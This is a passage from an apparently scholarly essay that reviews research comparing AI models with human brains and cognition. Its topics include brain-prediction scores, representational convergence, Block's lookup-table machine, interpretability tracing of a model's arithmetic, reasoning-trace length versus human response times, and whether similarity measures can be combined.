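Both models score 0.5 on V1, so they would tie on an ordinary benchmark. But the correlation with the human profile is almost 1 for model X and about −0.7 for model Y. Model Y may contain features that help predict many regions without being a good model of V1 in particular.

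The human profiles were consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six regions, they also agreed better than chance with an independent map of the brain's wiring, based on scans of 1,065 people. Every model matched the human profiles less well than people matched one another, and the models with the highest ordinary scores were often not the ones that matched the profiles best. V-JEPA 2 models did poorly on this comparison in most regions. Requiring a model to be among the best on both the score and the profile left far fewer candidates.

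Höfling and colleagues distinguish a tool that predicts brain activity from a model of how the brain works. V-JEPA 2 is currently an excellent predictive tool, but its poor profiles are evidence against treating its layers as models of particular brain regions.

### Which parts of the response a model predicts

Another weakness of a single score is that two models can get the same score by predicting different things, just as two pupils can both get 60% on an exam by answering different questions correctly. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to check for this, using scans of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times.

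Nakamura and colleagues divided the repeated scans of each person into two halves and used one half to predict the other. This showed which patterns of activity across voxels recur whenever the person sees the same picture, and which are noise. The first three patterns accounted for 89% of the total weight on average. They then used other people's brain activity and several networks to predict the same person's responses, and measured how much of each recurring pattern the predictions captured.

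On a scale from 0 to 1, other people's brains captured 0.96 of the strongest pattern and 0.87 of the top ten together. Networks varied more. In 29 cases, a trained network and an untrained copy with random weights predicted a region about equally well (accuracies within 0.01 of each other). In 23 of these cases, the two networks differed more in how much of the patterns they captured than 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains did. The trained network captured more in 21 of the 23.

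An untrained network can sometimes match a trained one on prediction accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about such scores. The new method reveals a difference that accuracy misses, and it favours the trained network. But Nakamura and colleagues tested it only on early and intermediate visual areas, and say that even full coverage wouldn't show that a whole model is brain-like. They also cite a 2026 study by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, who predicted network features from brain activity instead of the reverse. Some of the features that networks used to predict brain activity could not be recovered from that activity.

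### Language models and brain activity

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicted the recordings best. On one dataset it predicted all of the variation that wasn't noise, which they took as evidence that the brain may also be predicting the next word.

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, also found that untrained models predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Their explanation was that brains and untrained networks both respond similarly each time the same word appears. Training improved the predictions in the same brain regions, whatever the network's architecture. But the models that predicted text best did not reliably predict brain activity best.

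Other researchers suspected that much of the match came from features that have little to do with understanding language. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, concentrating on one in which people read short passages in a scanner. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had randomly split the sentences into training and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set, which made the brain response to it easy to predict.

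To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that encoded only which passage a sentence came from and how close together the sentences were. The predictor contained no information about words, but it outscored GPT2-XL and accounted for 82% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

They then repeated the analysis with whole passages kept together in either the training or the test set. GPT2-XL now explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in brain activity, before any correction for noise. The table shows how much of the variation GPT2-XL explained could also be explained by simple features, which the researchers added one at a time.

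| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus the meanings of individual words | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus which sense of a word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence position and length accounted for almost all of untrained GPT2-XL's success at predicting brain activity. This removes the main reason to think the architecture is brain-like before training. In the second dataset, recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface, the position of each word in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's success. In the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance once the researchers kept each story together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

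Unlike position and length, word meanings are an interesting source of similarity, because a model that groups "doctor" with "nurse", as the brain does, has learned something real about language. The results suggest that the similarity lies mostly in the meanings of individual words, and that the model's processing of words in context adds little. The two reading experiments had only nine and six participants, and Feghhi and colleagues accept that more data per person might show a bigger role for complex features.

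Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended the criticism to many more models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Position and word rate (how quickly words arrive) were competitive with trained language models and fully accounted for the success of untrained ones. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agrees about the faulty splits but attributes them to a particular line of papers. Hadidi and colleagues also note that many studies avoid these mistakes.

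### Replies to the criticism

Several later studies suggest that a real similarity remains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that the correlation between language models and brain scans held under new measures and with fewer model features, and that it was specific to models trained on human language. Position alone can't easily explain that specificity, since a model trained on other kinds of sequences could also represent position.

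*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports similar success in predicting brain activity as people listened to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, the layers that best predicted brain activity were not the ones we would expect if the similarity came from predicting words or compressing information. The study concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought but is weaker evidence that brains and models perform the same computations. This fits the view that they mostly share word meanings.

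*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tried to test whether resembling the brain helps a model process language. Researchers trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting the same text well. Compared with similar models that kept their resemblance to the brain, these models did worse on a wide range of language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The researchers conclude that language models need this resemblance to perform well on such tasks. But if a model predicts brain activity mainly through word meanings, training it to predict that activity badly could directly damage its grasp of word meanings. The experiment shows that some of the shared information is useful, but not that a model must organise language as the brain does.

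Most of this work studies people passively reading or listening, but Ismayilzada and colleagues studied people producing ideas. They compared people's brain activity with the internal activity of language models given the same instructions. Larger models and models that produced more original ideas were more similar to activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in creative thought. Both relationships were clearest before the model began to write its answer.

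Post-training also affected how closely models matched brain activity. The internal representations of a Llama 3.1 version trained for creativity resembled the brain activity behind people's more creative ideas, but not the activity behind their less creative ones. Those of a version trained on reasoning correlated negatively with the activity behind creative ideas. These results come from only a few versions of each model, so they don't establish that reasoning training generally makes models less brain-like.

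### Do capable models converge?

If a brain and a language model share some structure despite their different origins, perhaps any system that understands the world well will represent it in a similar way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph of a cat and the sentence "a cat is asleep" are both shadows of the same world, so a vision model and a language model that each learn enough about that world should represent it similarly.

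Huh and colleagues measured how similar two models were by comparing nearest neighbours. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that each model represented most similarly, and counted how many appeared on both lists. If three did, the score for that picture was 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. To compare vision with language, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, even when neither had trained on the other's kind of data.

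Huh and colleagues suggest that different AI models' representations converge because few representations work for many tasks at once. A model that only needs to separate cats from cars can use almost any difference between them, but one that must also judge distance, recognise materials and describe scenes has fewer options. Brains face many of the same tasks, so on this view their representations should converge with those of machines too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is limited because different senses pick up different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

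The language–vision scores reached about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, because each set of ten neighbours comes from roughly 1,000 pictures. The models clearly had something in common, but most of their neighbours differed.

### What survives correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike than they are because they are wider or deeper. Width affects some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), that compare all the similarities between inputs at once, much as RSA does. With a limited number of inputs, CKA gives unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises with the number of units per layer. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer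 models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and reran the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. They then rescaled each real score so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

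Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

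Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA because of how it treats the search for the best layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the whole structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, not only in how many inputs they compare at once, so the contrast between them needs careful interpretation. Both sides accept the evidence for shared neighbours, so the safest claim is currently that models converge on those.

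Other studies question why models become alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The average CKA was 0.86 between untrained models and only 0.61 between trained ones, so training had made them less alike. The trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The untrained models' score may partly reflect the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, but it still shows that high similarity needn't come from learning about the world.

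*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that similarity depended on a model's design. Three of the four models represented related concepts in a robustly similar way, but only one did so for true synonyms. Related words often appear together in text, while synonyms may not, so the models may be alike mainly because they learned from similar text.

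### Convergence with the brain

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that machines converge with people as they converge with one another, although one could happen without the other. Vision models that classified pictures more accurately were more similar to one another and also better at predicting human brain activity. In brain regions that respond to bodies, the typical model reached about 60% of the noise ceiling. In the models that did well, representations of closely related pictures also tended to vary along fewer dimensions.

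These results are correlations. Yu and colleagues also measured similarity to the brain by linear predictivity, so the models could share useful information with the brain while organising most of it differently. Feather and colleagues point out that any ideal way to represent the world would depend on a system's constraints, and biological constraints differ from those on computers. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may share a general-purpose description of natural images, but that as models become more capable, they solve their tasks in their own ways.

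*Convergence Without Understanding* draws a comparison with mammals. Different species have similar edge detectors in early visual cortex because there are edges wherever they live. But the brain systems that use this information to plan and act differ a great deal.

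## Do machines reach their answers by the same steps as people?

Two systems can represent the same numbers and still add them in different ways, so researchers also compare the steps between a question and its answer. Behaviour alone can't reveal those steps. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

### A machine that looks up every reply

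Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that someone could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each new sentence from the judge narrows the list further, and the machine picks again. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

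Block imagines a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only looks up clever replies that a programmer thought of in advance.

The main objection is that nobody could build such a table. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so a table that stored one conversation per particle would run out of particles by the sixth sentence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber concludes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no machine that merely memorises could pass a Turing test.

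Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Sensible replies can still be evidence of how a machine works. If a machine copes with long and unpredictable conversations, we can be confident that it isn't using a complete table and must have some more compact method, though we still don't know which. But a table is feasible when the questions are known in advance, since a test with 32 items needs only 32 entries.

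Block also imagines that we befriend Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to decide for that reason that they aren't intelligent. A machine that adds or argues by unfamiliar steps is less human-like, but by the same reasoning it may still be thinking.

### Tracing an addition

Researchers can now look inside a model for how it reaches an answer, at least for small parts of the process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given prompt, they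 drew a graph of which features activated which others. The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by changing features inside the real model and checking whether its answers changed as expected.

When the model calculated 36 + 59, two paths ran in parallel:

- A rough path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "the sum is near 92".
- An exact path combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produced "the sum ends in 5".

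The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A person using the schoolbook method would add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Like that person, the model uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the graph shows no step where it carries a 1.

The two methods should also produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, ten too low, and can make this mistake only on sums with a carry. The model would get 85 if its rough estimate fell below 90 and 105 if it rose above 100, so it could be off by ten in either direction, even on sums without a carry. Comparing errors could help distinguish the methods without access to the circuits.

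The feature for adding 6 and 9 also turned up in unexpected places, such as a list of references where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal began ended in 9, and adding 36 to it gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the addition.

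People's mental arithmetic is not always so different from a machine's. People reject a wildly wrong sum faster than a nearly right one, which suggests that they estimate as well as calculate. Someone good at arithmetic might turn 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 − 1. A fair comparison would include the methods people use in their heads as well as the one they learned at school.

On other prompts, researchers using the same tools found steps that most people would recognise. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin was also active. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In about half of the poems they examined, the model picked out possible rhyming words before it began the line.

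We can't infer from these cases how often the model works like a person. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes. Ways of reaching an answer that are easy to trace may also be the ones people find easiest to understand.

### Explanations that don't match the method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in this longer prompt, they found the same parallel paths as before. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gives it no insight into its own method.

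People can be wrong about their own thinking too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they often explained a choice they hadn't made.

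The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts much more accurately while working on a problem than when they explain themselves afterwards. Someone who has just carried a 1 was probably aware of doing so, whereas the shoppers were not aware of why they preferred the stockings on the right. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds therefore resembles a known human failing, but we would expect people to describe their own addition more accurately.

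Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. How much it does varies. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work by Weiyan Shi and others on openly available reasoning models. Between 30% and 60% of the models' "thinking steps" had little causal effect on their answers to maths questions, and removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. But *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when written reasoning does improve accuracy, the gain comes mainly from its relevant content, not its length or style.

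These traces also differ in content from what people say when they think aloud. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports that people reflected more on their own progress and switched more flexibly between ways of representing a problem, while models tended to write long, repetitive chains of reasoning. When asked to design a health care reform, for example, one person named a strategy, judged sources by their credibility and remarked that the result was surprising. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, also broke the problem into parts but rarely changed strategy or commented on its own reasoning.

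### Reasoning length and response time

Psychologists have long used response times to study steps that people can't report. If carrying takes an extra step, sums with a carry should take longer, and they usually do. In 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues extended this idea to reasoning models in a *PNAS* paper comparing them with people. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted the tokens in each model's reasoning, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware.

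People and models worked on seven kinds of problem: sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, judgements of whether statements were consistent, problems about relations, intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC grid puzzles. Sums were the least demanding for both, and grid puzzles the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports how closely the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tracked human response time. Among problems of the same kind, the average correlation was 0.57, so length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in response time. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between average length and average time was 0.97, but this rests on only seven points, and many measures of difficulty would also rank sums below grid puzzles. The correlation within kinds is better evidence that the same individual problems are demanding for both models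 and people.

Neither correlation shows that the steps are the same. In a letter to *PNAS*, Marin Dujmović compared the two systems to a bird and a car, whose behaviour can be correlated although they work differently. Sorting cards is a more precise example. One person takes each card in turn and slides it back past any higher cards (insertion), while another sorts small groups and repeatedly merges them. The table shows how many times each person compares two cards.

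| | 8 cards, in order | 8 cards, reversed | 16 cards, in order | 16 cards, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 7 | 28 | 15 | 120 |
| Merging | 12 | 12 | 32 | 32 |

Both methods take longer with more cards, so their times would correlate across packs of different sizes. Reversing the pack distinguishes them because it slows insertion but not merging. Researchers need changes like this, which make a problem harder for one method but not for another, to learn about the steps.

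In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) lengthened, shortened or removed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. This barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. On 12 addition problems, the model wrote roughly as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned to write more about harder problems because their training data paired those problems with longer solutions.

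If a model can answer correctly without its reasoning, the length of that reasoning doesn't measure work it had to do. But copying long solutions probably doesn't fully explain why reasoning length tracks human response times. In an earlier study, Hu, Wang and others examined smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The larger models had learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. The imitators' reasoning looked similar, but the average correlation between its length and human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. If the correlation came from copying demonstrations, we would expect it to be higher in the imitators.

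Hu and Wang also found that the correlation hardly changed when they set two GPT-OSS models to low, medium or high effort. This result adds little, because the settings barely changed the length of the reasoning, especially for sums. Their comparisons between kinds of sum are more useful. The models generally wrote more when a sum involved subtraction, a carry, more numbers or more digits, and people took longer on the same kinds of sum. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern.

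That is closer to the evidence we need because it depends on a particular step, not just on overall difficulty. It is also compatible with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, because a model might use parallel paths when it answers immediately but carry digits, as children learn to do in school, when it writes the sum out. De Varda and colleagues claim only that people and models spend effort in similar ways because the problems require it, not that they run the same algorithm.

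Researchers can also measure effort inside a model that writes no reasoning. The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* describes a study of how many layers a model needed to settle on an answer. People tended to be slower or make errors on inputs that needed more layers. Counting layers avoids the problem of padded reasoning, but like the other correlations, this one is clearer evidence that the same inputs are hard for models and people than that both follow the same steps.

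### Limits on memory and attention

The schoolbook method suits a mind that can't hold much at once. It deals with one column at a time and keeps the results on paper, so the person has to remember only a carried digit. Most adults can repeat a list of only about seven digits after hearing it once. Attention is also limited. When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, they usually choose the first response before starting on the second.

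Language models have different limits from people. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, the journal version of the puzzle study by Goldberg and colleagues, notes that models can access everything in a statement and question at once. This difference helps explain why hiding the statement hurt people's accuracy. Vankov and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which Centaur, the model trained to imitate people in experiments, repeated 256 digits perfectly. No ordinary person could do this, so Centaur had learned to predict people without acquiring their memory limits on that task.

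Models have bottlenecks of their own. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses scratch paper. Models that process pictures also struggle to track which features belong to which object when there are several. In 2024, Declan Campbell and colleagues compared these failures to the mistakes people make when they have too little time to attend to each object in turn.

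*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested whether written reasoning hurts models on tasks where thinking in words makes people perform worse, such as recognising faces or picking up the patterns of an artificial grammar. On three of these tasks, it made models worse too. On three others, where the harm to people seemed to depend on limits such as working memory, it either improved the models' performance or left it unchanged.

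### Would the same problems lead to the same steps?

In 2020, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argued that people think the way they do because they have little time, a small brain and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else. A machine without those limits would not need the strategies people use to cope with them, which is a reason to expect it to use different algorithms. Claude's method of addition fits this argument well, because its parallel paths suit a system that can do many things at once but few in sequence.

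Models also lack some habits people show when reasoning about causes. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each occur on half of all days, independently, and either one always wets the lawn. If the lawn is wet, the probability of rain is 67%. Learning that the sprinkler was on should bring that probability back down to 50%, but people typically lower their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most models don't share this bias and reason in a more rule-like way, while people seem to allow for unmentioned causes.

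Machines and people might use similar algorithms because difficult problems may have only a few efficient solutions, and human writing contains many of them. A model that has to predict the next line of a worked sum does better if it can carry out the next step. Models are also trained on many arguments that contain common human shortcuts and mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared people with 25 models on everyday reasoning and found similar errors, which they take as evidence of shared mechanisms. They also challenge the assumption that people reason from abstract principles while models merely match patterns. If people also match patterns, a model's failure to reason abstractly doesn't necessarily show that it reasons differently from people.

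Similar errors are better evidence of similar steps than similar accuracy is, but different methods can produce the same error, just as the two ways of adding can both give 85. A stronger test is to train a model with a human-like memory limit. If memory limits shape human strategies, the model should adopt more of those strategies, much as blurring pictures made an image model's mistakes more human-like. If its steps stay the same, memory limits matter less than this view predicts.

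Researchers can separate the influence of the problem from that of human text by studying models that learned without any text. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer only on sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock. It represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations, which is not how people learn to add. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that several language models used a related method for ordinary addition, even though their training text included human explanations of arithmetic. When a model does a sum without writing out the steps, its architecture and training seem to matter more than the method described in the text.

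Human text should have its strongest influence on a model's written reasoning, because the model first learned to write such reasoning from people. But rewards for correct answers may gradually change even these written steps. GPT-6 Astra's private shorthand for the ARC games could be an early sign of this change, or only a shorter notation for steps that a person would also take. Researchers could find out by translating the shorthand and checking whether people who solve the same games reach the same intermediate conclusions in the same order.

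## Can the separate measures be combined into one rigorous definition?

If measures of behaviour, generalisation, robustness and internal workings ranked AI systems in nearly the same order, we could treat human-likeness as a single quantity, and it would matter little which measure researchers chose. We can treat temperature as a single quantity partly because mercury, alcohol and electronic thermometers rank days in nearly the same order from cold to hot.

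### Do the axes move together?

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) checked whether such measures agree for vision models in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*. Most of their data came from Brain-Score, a public platform that scores models against primate brain recordings and the behaviour of people and monkeys. Eighty models had scores on all 69 measures. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically.

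Measures based on the same dataset or brain region tended to agree, but correlations between neural and behavioural scores were low and sometimes negative. Two measures from outside Brain-Score fit this pattern even less well. Similarity to people's odd-one-out choices, a behavioural measure, correlated more strongly with similarity to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioural measures. Whether a model relied on the same parts of a picture as people was not significantly correlated with any other measure.

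Noise probably explains some of the disagreement. Random error lowers the correlation between two measures, multiplying it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If half of the variation in each measure's scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.4 would be far too low for the measures to be interchangeable.

Another approach is to make models bigger and see which scores rise. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision models from scratch, varying their size and the number of training pictures. They measured how well each model predicted recordings from four visual areas, and whether it confused the same objects as primates did. Two curves summarise the results, where C is the computation used in training, in units of ten trillion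 operations:

- similarity in behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06
- similarity to the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

The brain score levels off at 0.48 of its maximum, while the behaviour score keeps rising towards 1. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that larger versions of current models might be enough to match human object recognition but won't produce better models of the visual brain. The first part of that conclusion holds only in the limit of extremely large amounts of computation, because with an exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining gap in behaviour takes 2^(1/0.06), or roughly 100,000, times as much computation.

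*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (November 2026) found the same levelling off in several kinds of brain recording and with measures other than linear predictivity. Adding training data helped more than adding parameters.

Even different measures of behaviour can move in opposite directions. *Model Connectomes* (2025) compared how improbable each word was according to a language model with how long 179 people took to read it. It replicated earlier studies' finding that larger models trained on more text match reading times less well. The match peaked at around the 250th iteration of training and then declined. So more training makes vision models' confusions more human-like, but past that point it makes language models worse at predicting where readers slow down.

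Some studies do find that scores on different measures rise together. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that language and vision models that do better on standard benchmarks also resemble the brain more. Similarity to the brain had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Yu and colleagues found that more accurate vision models predicted brain activity better. But both studies compared similarity to the brain with performance, which concerns whether a model is human-level rather than whether it behaves like a human.

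These results can be reconciled if the measures improve together only up to a point. A model that can barely recognise a dog will differ from people on every measure, and learning to recognise dogs will bring it closer to people on most of them. Höfling and colleagues cite recent evidence that improving vision models' performance no longer makes them more brain-like. In tests with distorted pictures, models' mistakes likewise became more human-like mainly while their accuracy was catching up with people's.

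### Changing one axis to see what happens to the others

We can't tell from correlations across models whether one kind of human-likeness causes another. Training on more pictures may make a model judge similarity more like a person and also handle unusual inputs better, without either change causing the other. A better test is to take one model, make it more human-like in a single respect, and see what else changes.

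Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this with several vision models. The models grouped closely related things sensibly, such as breeds of dog, but not broader categories. One placed lizards near plants and fruit because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The researchers corrected this in three steps:

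1. They adjusted a large vision model, the "teacher", so that its odd-one-out choices matched people's in the THINGS dataset, along with how uncertain people were. It then agreed with people 61.7% of the time, when the most any model could reach was about 66.7%.
2. The teacher judged ten million new sets of three photographs. In each set, two photographs came from one cluster of similar pictures and the third from another.
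3. They trained other models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including its uncertainty.

The researchers tested the result on new human judgements. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with most people's choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. The retrained models exceeded the agreement among the people themselves (62%), as any model close to the average person can. The correlation between a model's uncertainty about a set and the time people took to judge it also rose, from at most 0.18 in the original models to about 0.5 in the retrained ones.

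The training also improved performance on tasks it hadn't targeted. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when models had to learn categories from one example each. It also rose when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because they fool image models.

This is good evidence that making a model's representations more human-like can improve its generalisation and robustness. But the tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the retrained models extend categories as people do or fail on the same photographs as people. In the study by Demircan and colleagues, networks adjusted to match people's similarity judgements did not consistently predict how people learn new categories.

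An intervention can also change more than researchers intend. Extra training might help a model regardless of what it teaches, and a large teacher model may pass on useful knowledge that has nothing to do with people. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* shows how to control for the effect of extra training. Its comparison models had the same training as the ones that learned to predict brain activity badly, but with the brain scans shuffled. The shuffled scans no longer matched the text, so any difference between the two groups of models should come from information about the brain.

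The same researchers also did the reverse, training a model to predict brain activity better. It improved relative to the other retrained models in every area of language they tested. The effect runs in both directions, which strengthens the causal claim, though the results for GPT-2, the oldest of the text-generating models tested, were weak or inconsistent.

Other interventions, such as adversarial training, improve one score but worsen another. So the axes are related, but not closely enough for a score on one to substitute for scores on the others.

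### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman would not have expected a single scale of similarity. In his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, he argued that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until we name the respects in which they are alike. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and none of these groupings is the correct one.

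Goodman also argued that counting shared properties doesn't help. If every possible group of a person, a chatbot and a pocket calculator counts as a property its members share, then any two of them share exactly two properties, one that belongs to just those two and one that belongs to all three. To conclude that the chatbot is more like the person than the calculator is, we have to treat some properties as more important than others, and importance depends on who is comparing and why.

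Psychologists have replied that similarity is less arbitrary than this suggests. Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner argued in 1993 that the process of comparing two things helps determine which respects matter, in ways researchers can predict from experiments. Their argument explains how people judge similarity, but it doesn't establish which respects should count when a researcher compares a machine with a person.

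Goodman's argument is a problem for overall scores that combine many results, but not for specific claims. "This network fails on the same blurred photographs as people" specifies the respect in which the two are alike, and it is true or false whatever anyone's interests are. Cloos and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about measures of brain activity in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, writing that choosing a measure is a commitment to what we care about in the two systems.

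Two invented systems show how much an overall score depends on that choice:

| | Behaviour | Robustness | Internal workings | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

With equal weights, B ranks as more human-like. A ranks higher if behaviour counts for more than 40% of the total, assuming the other two measures share the rest equally. We couldn't work out which weights are right by measuring A or B further. A company that wants simulated customers has good reason to prefer A, while a neuroscientist might prefer B.

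Giving each measure equal weight isn't neutral either. Brain-Score averages a model's neural and behavioural scores, but the behavioural scores varied more between models, so they largely determined the ranking. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the overall score and neural scores for only 33% (the two overlap, so they total more than 100%). The top two models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

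Ahlert and colleagues tried two alternatives. When they rescaled every measure to have the same spread before averaging, the new ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original. When they instead averaged each model's ranks across the measures, the correlation was only 0.47. All three methods are reasonable, so a claim that one model is the most brain-like may depend on a choice of method that few readers would notice.

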